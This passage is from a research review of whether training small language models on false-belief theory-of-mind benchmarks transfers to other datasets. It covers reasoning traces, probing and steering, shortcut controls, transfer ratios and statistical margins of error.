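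To answer an attitude question, a model has to combine what a character saw with what the character wants, for example that Sam loves the rubber duck that Amy has taken away. Tracking beliefs is only part of this task, so it would be surprising if training on locations alone were enough.

The evidence that training on other mental states improves belief reasoning is also weak. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned models on negotiation dialogues, with questions about desires, intentions and beliefs, and then tested them on FANToM's belief questions. Accuracy improved by around 10 to 50%, and adding ToMi to the training generally gave the best results. These gains may not show transfer from other mental states, because the training included belief questions. The best result they highlight is also only 51.6%, for Llama-3.1-8B in Chinese. If these questions had two options, as FANToM's usually do,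 that is about chance, and the models may only have stopped favouring the wrong option.

Training on many mental states doesn't guarantee broad improvement either, since Shinoda and colleagues' model lost 17 points on SocialIQa after training on ToMATO. Even with beliefs alone, recognising what someone believes and predicting what they will do are separate problems for current models.

Newer tests allow a more precise experiment. *CogToM* (2026) covers 36 social abilities, including emotion, desire and intention. It separates emotions that depend on what a person believes from emotions that a memory triggers. If training on false-belief stories improves a model's belief tracking, the training should help more with questions about belief-dependent emotions than with questions about memory-triggered ones. A similar improvement on both would suggest that the model had become better at answering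 questions about emotions in general.

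## What do reasoning traces and internal representations show about a shared mechanism?

Small language models internally represent some information about what characters believe, and this information can affect their answers to several kinds of question. There is much less evidence that training on one dataset strengthens a mechanism that the model then uses on another. A model's written reasoning is easier to study than its internal workings but is unreliable evidence of them, because a model can write a sound explanation without relying on it or give a false explanation for a correct answer.

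### Reasoning that gets shorter as scores rise

Lu and colleagues found that their models with up to 3 billion parameters wrote less and less during reinforcement learning, which they call "reasoning collapse." Their 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long responses. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning on 600 fourth-order questions for its logic and its accuracy about the story.

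| Model | Rating of the reasoning (0 to 1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 0.42 | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 0.60 | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (long-context), before training | 0.52 | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (long-context), after training | 0.72 | 94.5% |

GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning of GPT-4o and the trained 7B model almost the same, but the 7B model was right twice as often. The trained 3B model's reasoning was rated only slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's, yet it answered almost three times as many questions correctly. Much of the trained models' lead must therefore come from something other than better reasoning in their written traces. GPT-4.1 could also see the correct answers, which may have led it to give higher ratings to models that reached them.

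The 3B model's rating rose even as its responses got shorter, so "collapse" describes the 0.5B and 1.5B models better. Those two often just repeated the answer or copied words from the prompt.

Individual examples show that a model's reasoning and its answer can be only loosely connected. In one ToMi story, Emily and Ava are in a dining room with a pumpkin in a basket. Ava goes to the study, and Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The trained 3B model correctly answered that Emily thinks Ava will look in the basket, but falsely claimed in its explanation that the story doesn't mention any move. A model that always named the first container would have given the same answer.

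One ExploreToM question is which room Abigail thinks Kayla will search for a backpack. The trained 7B model wrote that Abigail leaves the tent before Kayla arrives, then wrote in the next sentence that Abigail doesn't leave the tent. It still got the answer right, because the tent is the only room in the story.

Whether reasoning improves seems to depend on the training data. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rate reasoning out of 10. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, logical consistency on OpenToM rose from 4.2 to 8.3. After the same kind of training on ExploreToM, which had failed their shortcut audit, consistency on ExploreToM fell from 4.5 to 1.0. Faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but this doesn't show real reasoning, because the model wrote almost nothing and so had little opportunity to invent facts.

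### Giving one model's reasoning to another

To test whether the reasoning contains useful information, both groups also gave it to a model that had not had the training. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Zhong and colleagues used the original Qwen model.

| Reasoning written by | Questions | Reader alone | Reader with full reasoning | Reader with conclusion or answer removed | Writer's own score |
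|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B (long-context), Lu and colleagues | fourth-order | 30.5% | 91.8% | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| Trained 3B, Lu and colleagues | fourth-order | 30.5% | 76.2% | 55.8% | 88.2% |
| Trained 7B, Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46.4% | not tested | 74.7% | 89.1% |
| Trained 7B, Zhong and colleagues | ToMATO | 67.5% | not tested | 82.0% | 90.0% |

The gains are large, so the reasoning clearly helps a model that reads it. But Lu and colleagues cut only the final sentence, which doesn't always remove the answer. In the 7B model's reasoning about Ella and the tomato, three earlier sentences already state the correct answer, that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, so GPT-4o-mini could have copied it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that what the reasoning conveys needs further study.

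The 3B model's result suggests a gap between its written reasoning and how it reached its answers. It answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o-mini, given the 3B model's full reasoning, answered 76.2% correctly. So on at least 12% of the questions, the 3B model was right and GPT-4o-mini was wrong. GPT-4o-mini may have misread some good reasoning, but it is also likely that the 3B model often found the answer in a way that its text doesn't describe.

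Even a perfect result for the reader wouldn't prove that the writer used its own reasoning, because the writer could settle on an answer first and then write a justification that would still help the reader. A better test would change one fact halfway through the trained model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model is using the written reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in about 15% of the trained model's errors, where the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option. Around half of its genuine mistakes came from losing track of the person or object in question, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one.

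Writing out the reasoning seems to matter for some questions. For a 7B model, it made a large difference on OpenToM's attitude questions but gave no advantage on ExploreToM, where simple rules often work.

All of these tests used questions similar to the training data, so they provide evidence about how the models handle a familiar task but not about whether the same reasoning carries over to a different one.

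### Why attention maps are weak evidence

Zhong and colleagues also compared attention maps. When a language model produces a word, its attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier word. Components called attention heads calculate these weights in every layer. The researchers averaged the weights over all the heads in the last layer.

In one story, the question is how Matthew feels about what Grant has done. The answer depends on two sentences, one stating that Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and another describing how the banana was moved away from him. The model trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning focused on these two sentences. The untrained model, also reasoning step by step, spread its attention widely and often focused on irrelevant details about Grant.

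The researchers then checked 100 examples, half from OpenToM and half from ToMATO. Three PhD students marked the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. In 89% of the examples, the three sentences the trained model attended to most included all the marked ones, or three of them if more than three were marked. Without the same figure for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of this came from training.

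A more basic problem is that the maps show where the model takes information from, but not what it does with it. A model that always names the last container would need to attend to the last move, and so would a model that works out who saw that move. Simply restating an event can also draw attention to the sentence that describes it. By the last layer, earlier layers have passed information between words, so the representation of one word can contain facts from other parts of the story. Blocking the model's access to a sentence and checking whether its answer changes would provide stronger evidence.

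### Finding beliefs inside a model

Probing and causal intervention are ways to study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a particular fact from the activations, such as whether a character holds a certain belief. It can show that the information is present, but showing that the information affects the answer requires causal intervention, which changes one internal part of the model and measures the effect. Steering, one form of causal intervention, adds a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations and measures how the answers change.

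Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probing and steering on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They gave the models BigToM stories followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". If Noor has missed the swap, the statement is false in reality but true according to Noor. For each attention head, a probe estimated the probability that the statement was true:

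probability = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the head's activations, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Separate probes learned to predict what is true in reality and what the character believes is true.

In Mistral, many attention heads held information about reality. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. The model therefore had some information about the character's point of view, even though it answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly.

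The researchers then looked for a direction that represents "the character believes this, and it is false", and added it to the most informative heads. They found the direction using questions about what a character believes, and also tested it on questions about what the character will do and what the character must have believed, given their actions. Each story had a true-belief and a false-belief version, and the last column gives the share of stories for which the model answered both correctly.

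| Question and model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe? Mistral | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| What does the character believe? DeepSeek | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |
| What will the character do? Mistral | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| What will the character do? DeepSeek | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| What must the character have believed? Mistral | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
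| What must the character have believed? DeepSeek | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

Steering raised false-belief scores in all six cases, while random directions had little effect. On the action questions, Mistral did about as well with a direction found for other questions as with one found for the action questions (33% and 31% on both versions). Zhu and colleagues think the results suggest that the directions represent beliefs fairly generally.

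This is some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism, but the last column is a reason for caution. True-belief scores fell in every case, so part of the effect is a general shift towards answering that the character is wrong. This shift explains almost all of DeepSeek's gain on belief questions, where the false-belief score rose by 27 points but the share of stories with both versions right rose by only 1. Mistral's 27-point gain in the share with both versions right is much harder to explain that way.

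The three types of question also come from the same dataset, BigToM, and use the same kind of story. Each story states outright whether the character sees the change. The researchers found that the directions respond strongly to this part of the story, along with the character's wishes and the event itself. A direction that depends on words like "does not see" might not work on a story that only says Sally left the room, or on a FANToM conversation.

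Zhu and colleagues studied existing models and did not train them on a false-belief dataset. They suggest that future work could study how belief representations develop during training. For transfer, the most useful comparison would be to find a belief direction in the same model before and after training on ExploreToM, then test whether it affects answers on FANToM more strongly after training.

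### What the word "thinks" does

An internal direction can have little to do with tracking beliefs even if it works across many stories. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on 192 short passages about moved objects. The passages came in true-belief and false-belief versions and ended either with the word "thinks", as in "John thinks the book is in the ...", or with an action, as in "John goes to get the book from the ...". Both endings should have the same answer.

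The ending made a big difference. These are the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, after its initial training on general text:

| Ending | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 19% |
| "goes to get" | 54% | 90% |

With "thinks", the model nearly always treated the character's belief as false, even when the character had watched the move. The researchers suggest that it learned this from ordinary language. People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they are unsure or believe it's closed. If they know it's open, they are more likely to say "Alex knows".

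To test this explanation, the researchers took the difference between OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations for the two endings and used this "think" vector to steer the model. They calculated it from 11 scenarios at a time and tested it on the twelfth. Adding the vector to the model's activations for false-belief passages with the "goes to get" ending improved the answers, and subtracting it made them worse. The effects were the opposite for true-belief passages with the same ending.

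This vector makes the model more likely to answer that the character is wrong, whatever the character saw, whereas a vector for real belief tracking should help with both kinds of passage. It is a shared internal feature, since it works on a scenario the researchers left out when calculating it, but the feature is a response to a word.

Training on false-belief data could strengthen the same habit. Many questions in these datasets contain "think", and the answer often differs from reality. A model that learned to associate the word even more strongly with mistakes could improve on false-belief questions across several datasets, and its activations might change in similar ways on all of them. The habit would reduce its accuracy only on true-belief questions.

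*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of what a character knows. It compared 41 open models with people on the same 192 passages. In 14 of the models, the probabilities of the two locations clearly depended on whether the character had been there for the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

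People also assumed a false belief more often when the passage ended with "thinks", and this effect was about as large in people as in the average model. But what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language are enough, in principle, to explain the effect of "thinks" in people, but not the full effect of what a character knows. The sample didn't include the strongest commercial models, which might have come closer to people.

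A model in a transfer experiment may therefore already have both a limited sensitivity to what characters know and a bias linked to the word "thinks", and training could strengthen either one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite earlier work that isolated parts of models that seem to specialise in false-belief tasks. Trott and colleagues suggest testing whether models use the same parts for many kinds of story. This would test for a shared mechanism more directly than comparing scores.

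### Was the ability already there?

Saxena and colleagues tested how much they could elicit from a model without changing it permanently. They put up to four answered questions into the prompt, either about the same story as the test question or about other stories. They also briefly trained the model on the same-story questions, then reset it before the next test.

| Hi-ToM | No help | Examples from the same story | Examples from other stories | Brief training on the same story |
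|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 32.6% | 39.5% | 29.3% | 47.3% |

Llama's 19-point improvement without any change to its parameters is weaker evidence of elicitation than it looks, because the answered examples reveal information about the test story. Four examples can include the answers to all the other questions about a Hi-ToM story. Deeply nested questions often have the same answer as shorter ones, so a model can often succeed by copying an answer it has just seen. For this reason, Llama's score isn't comparable to that of the Llama model that Sclar and colleagues trained on ExploreToM, even though both are about 59%.

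With the examples from other stories, which are a fairer test of elicitation, Llama gained only 1 point, Qwen gained 7.5, and GPT-oss-20B lost 3. A few examples therefore don't reproduce what training on ExploreToM did for Llama. That training may have taught Llama something new, or brought out an ability that needs many more examples to emerge.

The evidence for elicitation is stronger on SimpleToM. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the checkout. Llama correctly answered 99.4% of questions like "Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?" but only 28.9% of questions about what the character will do next, such as whether Mary will pay for the chips or report the mould. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model usually predicted that people would act on information they didn't have.

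Saxena and colleagues then repeated the model's own answer to the awareness question before asking what Mary would do. This reminder raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2% without adding any new information. If training had caused the same rise, researchers could easily have concluded that the model had learned to predict behaviour from beliefs.

However, the near-perfect awareness score is less impressive because SimpleToM's characters are always unaware. This also means the right prediction is always what an unaware person would do. The reminder could have raised the prediction score by making the model favour that option, without helping it connect beliefs to actions. Testing the model on stories in which Mary knows about the mould would help rule this out.

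Llama's answers to judgement questions also suggest that it didn't gain a general ability to apply beliefs. When asked whether it was reasonable for Mary to buy the chips, the model should take into account that she didn't know about the mould. The reminder raised its score on such questions only from 26.2% to 34.0%, which is still below guessing. An answered example about someone's behaviour raised the score on behaviour questions to 66.0% but lowered the score on judgement questions to 14.0%.

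So a large gain after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that a model has learned a new skill. On SimpleToM's behaviour questions, a reminder alone raised Llama's score by 34 points, and only a gain beyond that would need another explanation. On Hi-ToM, examples from other stories barely changed the same model's score, which makes it more plausible that training on ExploreToM taught it something. It could have learned a better way of tracking beliefs or the conventions of stories written by a program.

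## How should a fair transfer test be designed?

A higher score on the target task means little by itself, so a fair test also compares the trained model with control models that received other training and includes questions on which a shortcut and real belief tracking give different answers. None of the transfer experiments described so far takes all of these precautions, although researchers have already used most of them.

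Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM makes it better at tracking beliefs on ToMATO.

### Choosing the datasets

The source and target tasks should come from different generators, so that the model can't improve on the target just by learning how one program builds its stories. ExploreToM and ToMi are a poor pair because ExploreToM's program can produce ToMi's plots. OpenToM and ToMATO are a better pair because OpenToM's stories are about moved objects, while ToMATO's conversations come from two role-playing models.

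Both datasets also passed the shortcut audit by Zhong and colleagues, so a simple rule is less likely to explain any gain. But the audit examines each dataset separately and could miss a weak pattern they share. Soubki and Rambow recommend training a simple model on every new benchmark. In a transfer test, the researcher can also try that small model on the target. If a model with 110 million parameters gains about as much on ToMATO as the large model, the gain probably comes from a shared shortcut or answer format. If the small model gains nothing, that is weaker evidence against this explanation, because the small model may not have learned the source task.

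The researcher should also check whether the target was in the model's pretraining data. If it was, training on OpenToM might bring out answers the model had memorised. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find their false-belief scenarios there. The training data for Llama and Qwen models isn't public, so researchers need indirect tests, such as checking whether the model can continue a test item word for word. A safer option is to generate new target items after the model's release. This rules out memorised answers, but the model may still be familiar with the Sally-Anne plot.

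### Training the control models

The researcher should train several copies of the same model, each on a different training set but with the same number of items and training steps, because one trained model isn't enough to separate the possible causes of a gain.

| Training set | What a gain on ToMATO could come from |
|---|---|
| OpenToM's belief questions | belief tracking, or anything in the next three rows |
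| Reality and memory questions about the same stories | state tracking, answer format, familiarity with such stories |
| Unrelated reading questions with the same kinds of answers | answer format, general practice at answering questions |
| OpenToM's stories without any questions | familiarity with such stories |
| ToMATO's own training questions | anything that helps on ToMATO, including its shortcuts |

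If the first model does no better than the second on ToMATO's belief questions, training on beliefs gave no benefit beyond that of training on state tracking. The second model should train on stories in which people's beliefs differ, so that it doesn't learn to treat beliefs as always matching reality, as some models in the ExploreToM mixture experiment may have done.

Even so, this control may hide some real progress. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested open models saved at different points in training. They used factual prompts such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the ..." alongside false-belief passages. The models generally learned to complete the factual prompts earlier and more accurately than the false-belief passages. If belief tracking depends on state tracking,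 better state tracking could let the control model use a belief-tracking ability it already had, so it would improve on beliefs too.

Saxena and colleagues tried something close to the control without questions. They trained models for three steps, either on answered questions about Hi-ToM stories or only on the text of the same stories. Training on answered questions led to scores 13.0 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7 points higher for GPT-oss-20B, while training on the text alone brought no improvement. Exposure to the stories therefore seems to do little by itself, at least over so few steps.

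### Prompts and stopping points

Every model should get the same set of prompts, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one with a few answered examples from other stories. The researcher can use source questions to pick the best prompt for each model, then compare the models using those prompts. Otherwise, the trained model may score higher only because the untrained model had a bad prompt.

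A good prompt can raise a score without any training, as the reminder did on SimpleToM. A poor prompt can also hide the effect of training. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.7% on Hi-ToM both before and after brief training with the ordinary prompt. With structured prompts, it scored 43.8% before training and 53.7% after, so the estimated effect of training was either zero or about 10 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

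The prompt can determine whether a model seems to have an ability at all. In preliminary tests for *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), models with only pretraining failed a second-order false-belief task when it was presented as plain text completion. With a more explicitly structured prompt, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters answered nearly every question correctly.

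The researcher also has to decide when to stop training without looking at the target scores, for example by using separate questions from the source dataset, as Sarangi and Salam did. Otherwise, a temporary rise in the ToMATO score could be mistaken for transfer.

### Questions that expose a shortcut

The target should contain equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief items, because a model can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other. Rivière and colleagues saw this late in the pretraining of Olmo2 13B, when its accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief passages ending in "thinks" but rose on false-belief passages that didn't mention what the character thought. A test without true-belief items would have shown only the improvement.

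The order in which a story mentions the locations should also vary. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, used passages that mention the original location first in half the versions and last in the other half. They combined each order with both true and false beliefs, so a model that always names the first or last location scores 50%. The second-order task in *Belief-reality separation* also mentions both possible answers in random order, so a model can't solve it by copying a mentioned answer or choosing the most recent one.

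It also helps to ask about a different character in the same story. Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who had moved the object and so always knows where it is. Olmo2 13B still leaned towards the old location when the other character had missed the move, so it hadn't separated the two characters' beliefs. A model trained on OpenToM might likewise learn to notice that somebody in a story is mistaken without learning who, and this question would reveal that.

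Jones and colleagues provide a control for tests of deeper nesting. Their stories contain chains of up to seven mental states ("Anne knows that Bob believes ...") and equally long chains of relations that don't involve minds, such as "Stephen has Biology with Megan's sister Lauren". If training improves performance on both equally, the model has probably become better at following nested descriptions in general.

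### Rewriting a story so that the answer changes

Counterfactual rewrites test whether a model responds to the fact that determines the answer. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the decisive words in OpenToM and ToMATO items, change them and check the result. For instance, changing "like" to "dislike" can reverse how a character feels about losing an object.

The useful measure is flip consistency, the share of correctly answered originals for which the model also gets the rewrite right. Zhong and colleagues report a lower bound for it:

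lowest possible flip consistency = (original accuracy + rewritten accuracy − 1) / original accuracy

Suppose a model answers 89 of 100 originals and 81 of their rewrites correctly. It makes 11 mistakes on the originals and 19 on the rewrites, so at most 30 pairs contain a mistake. It therefore gets both versions right in at least 70 pairs, which is 79% of the 89 pairs whose original it answered correctly.

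The same two accuracies also set an upper limit, because the model can't get more pairs right than it gets rewrites right.

| Dataset and training | Original | Rewritten | Possible flip consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, none | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0 to 1 |
| OpenToM, supervised | 83.1% | 66.0% | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| OpenToM, reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| ToMATO, none | 69.0% | 68.0% | 0.54 to 0.99 |
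| ToMATO, supervised | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| ToMATO, reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 0.84 to 0.95 |

The ranges for the two training methods barely touch on either dataset, so the model trained with reinforcement learning was almost certainly more consistent on these items. The true difference may be larger than the measured difference, because Zhong and colleagues found that most of that model's remaining errors came from rewrites with an ambiguous answer. Anyone with the individual answers can calculate flip consistency exactly, without the bound.

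These models had trained on the dataset that Zhong and colleagues rewrote. A transfer test should rewrite the target items instead. It also needs rewrites that make a similar change without changing the correct answer, because a model can flip its answer just by reacting to a word. In the Sally-Anne story, one rewrite could let Sally watch the move through the window, which changes her belief, and another could let only a neighbour watch, so that Sally's belief stays the same. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer only in the first case.

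### How much of the possible gain transferred?

A gain of 5 points is large if training on the target itself adds only 10, and small if it adds 60. A simple ratio makes such results easier to compare:

transfer ratio = target gain from training on the source / target gain from training on the target

A ratio of 1 means that training on the source helped as much as training on the target, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative ratio means that it hurt. The studies described here don't report this ratio, but the scores in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* are enough to calculate it. For training on ExploreToM and testing on Hi-ToM, with the untrained model reasoning before it answers, the ratio is

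(37.1 − 44.4) / (82.9 − 44.4) = −0.19

and in the other direction it is

(56.9 − 57.5) / (85.1 − 57.5) = −0.02

| Source and target | Baseline: untrained model reasons first | Baseline: untrained model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM to Hi-ToM | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Hi-ToM to ExploreToM | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| ExploreToM to FANToM | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Hi-ToM to FANToM | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| FANToM to Hi-ToM | −0.07 | +0.03 |
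| FANToM to ExploreToM | −0.11 | −0.25 |

None of the six ratios shows a meaningful benefit with either baseline. But the choice of baseline affects which transfer looks most harmful, so the values shouldn't be used to rank the datasets.

The same calculation gives better results for reinforcement learning in Zhong and colleagues' models, which were trained on OpenToM. The ratio for reinforcement learning is 0.13 on ToMATO and 0.28 on ExploreToM, compared with −0.52 and 0.04 for supervised fine-tuning. Even in the best case, transfer achieved little more than a quarter of what direct training did.

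The ratio becomes unstable when training on the target adds only a few points, for instance because the model already scored near the maximum. It also depends on how many items each model trained on. If the target has a shortcut, as Hi-ToM does, direct training may teach the shortcut, and the ratio will then be low even if the source taught something real about beliefs.

Gains from the answer format can also inflate the ratio. Subtracting the score of a control model helps:

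adjusted ratio = (score after source training − control score) / (score after target training − control score)

If training on the source task adds 20 points, training on the target task adds 40, and training on unrelated questions adds 12, the ordinary ratio is 20/40, or 0.50. Subtracting the 12 points from both gains gives an adjusted ratio of 8/28, or 0.29.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that a model has no theory of mind. Jones and colleagues note that people's scores on different theory-of-mind tests don't necessarily correlate. We therefore shouldn't expect a ratio near 1 even from a model that reasons about minds as people do.

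### How many questions are enough?

A score from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. If a model's accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points with 30 questions, ±10 with 100, ±5.5 with 300 and ±4 with 600. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times as large if they come from separate sets of questions of the same size.

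Many of the small gains in the transfer experiments are well within these limits. The first row of this table shows the best OpenToM result among Sarangi and Salam's seven models, and the second shows their best result on FANToM's list questions. The third and fourth come from the first-person video experiment in *Reality vs Counterfactual*.

| Target | Change | Questions | Margin for the change |
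|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | +2.6 points | 600 | ±5.5 |
| FANToM lists | +2.9 | probably 500 | ±6.2 |
| EgoTaskQA, beliefs | +13.3 | 30 | ±25 |
| EgoTaskQA, all categories | +5.8 | 120 | ±13 |
| ToMATO, after reinforcement learning on OpenToM | +2.9 | about 5,400, if the whole benchmark | ±1.7 |

Only the last gain is clearly larger than its margin, and even that gain may not reflect better belief tracking. Large margins also make it hard to rule out transfer. With 300 ExploreToM questions, the ratio of −0.02 for training on Hi-ToM is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3.

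Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing both models on the same questions and comparing their answers one by one, which can narrow the margin of error without adding questions. Suppose a score rises from 60 to 66 out of 100. If the trained model corrected six mistakes and made no new ones, the margin for the gain is about ±5 points. If it corrected 20 and made 14 new ones, the margin is about ±11, and the gain could easily be due to chance. When a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong, a test needs roughly 620 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain.

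Several questions about the same story provide less information than the same number about different stories, because a model that misreads the story may get all of them wrong. With 600 questions about 120 stories and a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same story, the margin of error grows from about ±4 to ±6 percentage points. The researcher can account for this by resampling whole stories, rather than individual questions, when estimating the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

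Testing many models on many datasets also makes at least one false positive more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, however many questions the test has. Three runs per model, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, is a sensible minimum, and the researcher should report each run's score as well as the average.

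### Is question answering the wrong test?

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. People usually act on their predictions, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume a language model will.

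Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player loses compared with the best possible play:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward)

Against a partner who always plays Rock, choosing at random costs 1 point per round on average.

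| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. DeepSeek's reasoning model played almost perfectly despite predicting badly, but its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round. Even when the prompt stated the partner's next move, Llama-3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round.

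These models are old, but newer ones show a similar gap in harder tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models on tasks in which several agents have to coordinate. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45.0% of questions about beliefs correctly on average, but none completed the same task in all three attempts. Poor planning, as well as difficulty using beliefs, could explain these failures.

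Riemer and colleagues are right that a gain on ToMATO wouldn't show that a model will use what it has learned about beliefs when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and describes it as a deeper criticism than data leakage or superficial heuristics. Zhong and colleagues list their reliance on question answering as a limitation for the same reason.

But question answering can still support the narrower claim that learning on one set of questions carries over to another. Games also have shortcuts. The simple learning program in the table does well by learning which moves work, without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because they define theory of mind by what a player can do, not how it does it. But anyone who wants to know whether a model tracks beliefs needs to know how it succeeds, so games need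 the same controls as datasets.

Riemer and colleagues also consider the objection that fine-tuning would easily give models functional theory of mind. They agree that models would learn to solve their simple games through reinforcement learning, but point out that most services don't retrain a model for each user. Training directly on the games would therefore prove little. It would be more informative to train a model on false-belief questions and then measure whether it *acts* differently.

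For example, the model could work with a partner who needs an ingredient that someone has moved. The model should tell the partner where the ingredient is only if the partner didn't see the move. Otherwise it should continue its own work, so a model that always tells the partner would lose points. The researcher could compare this model with the same control models as before. The task should be easy enough for the untrained model to succeed occasionally, so that a small improvement would be visible.
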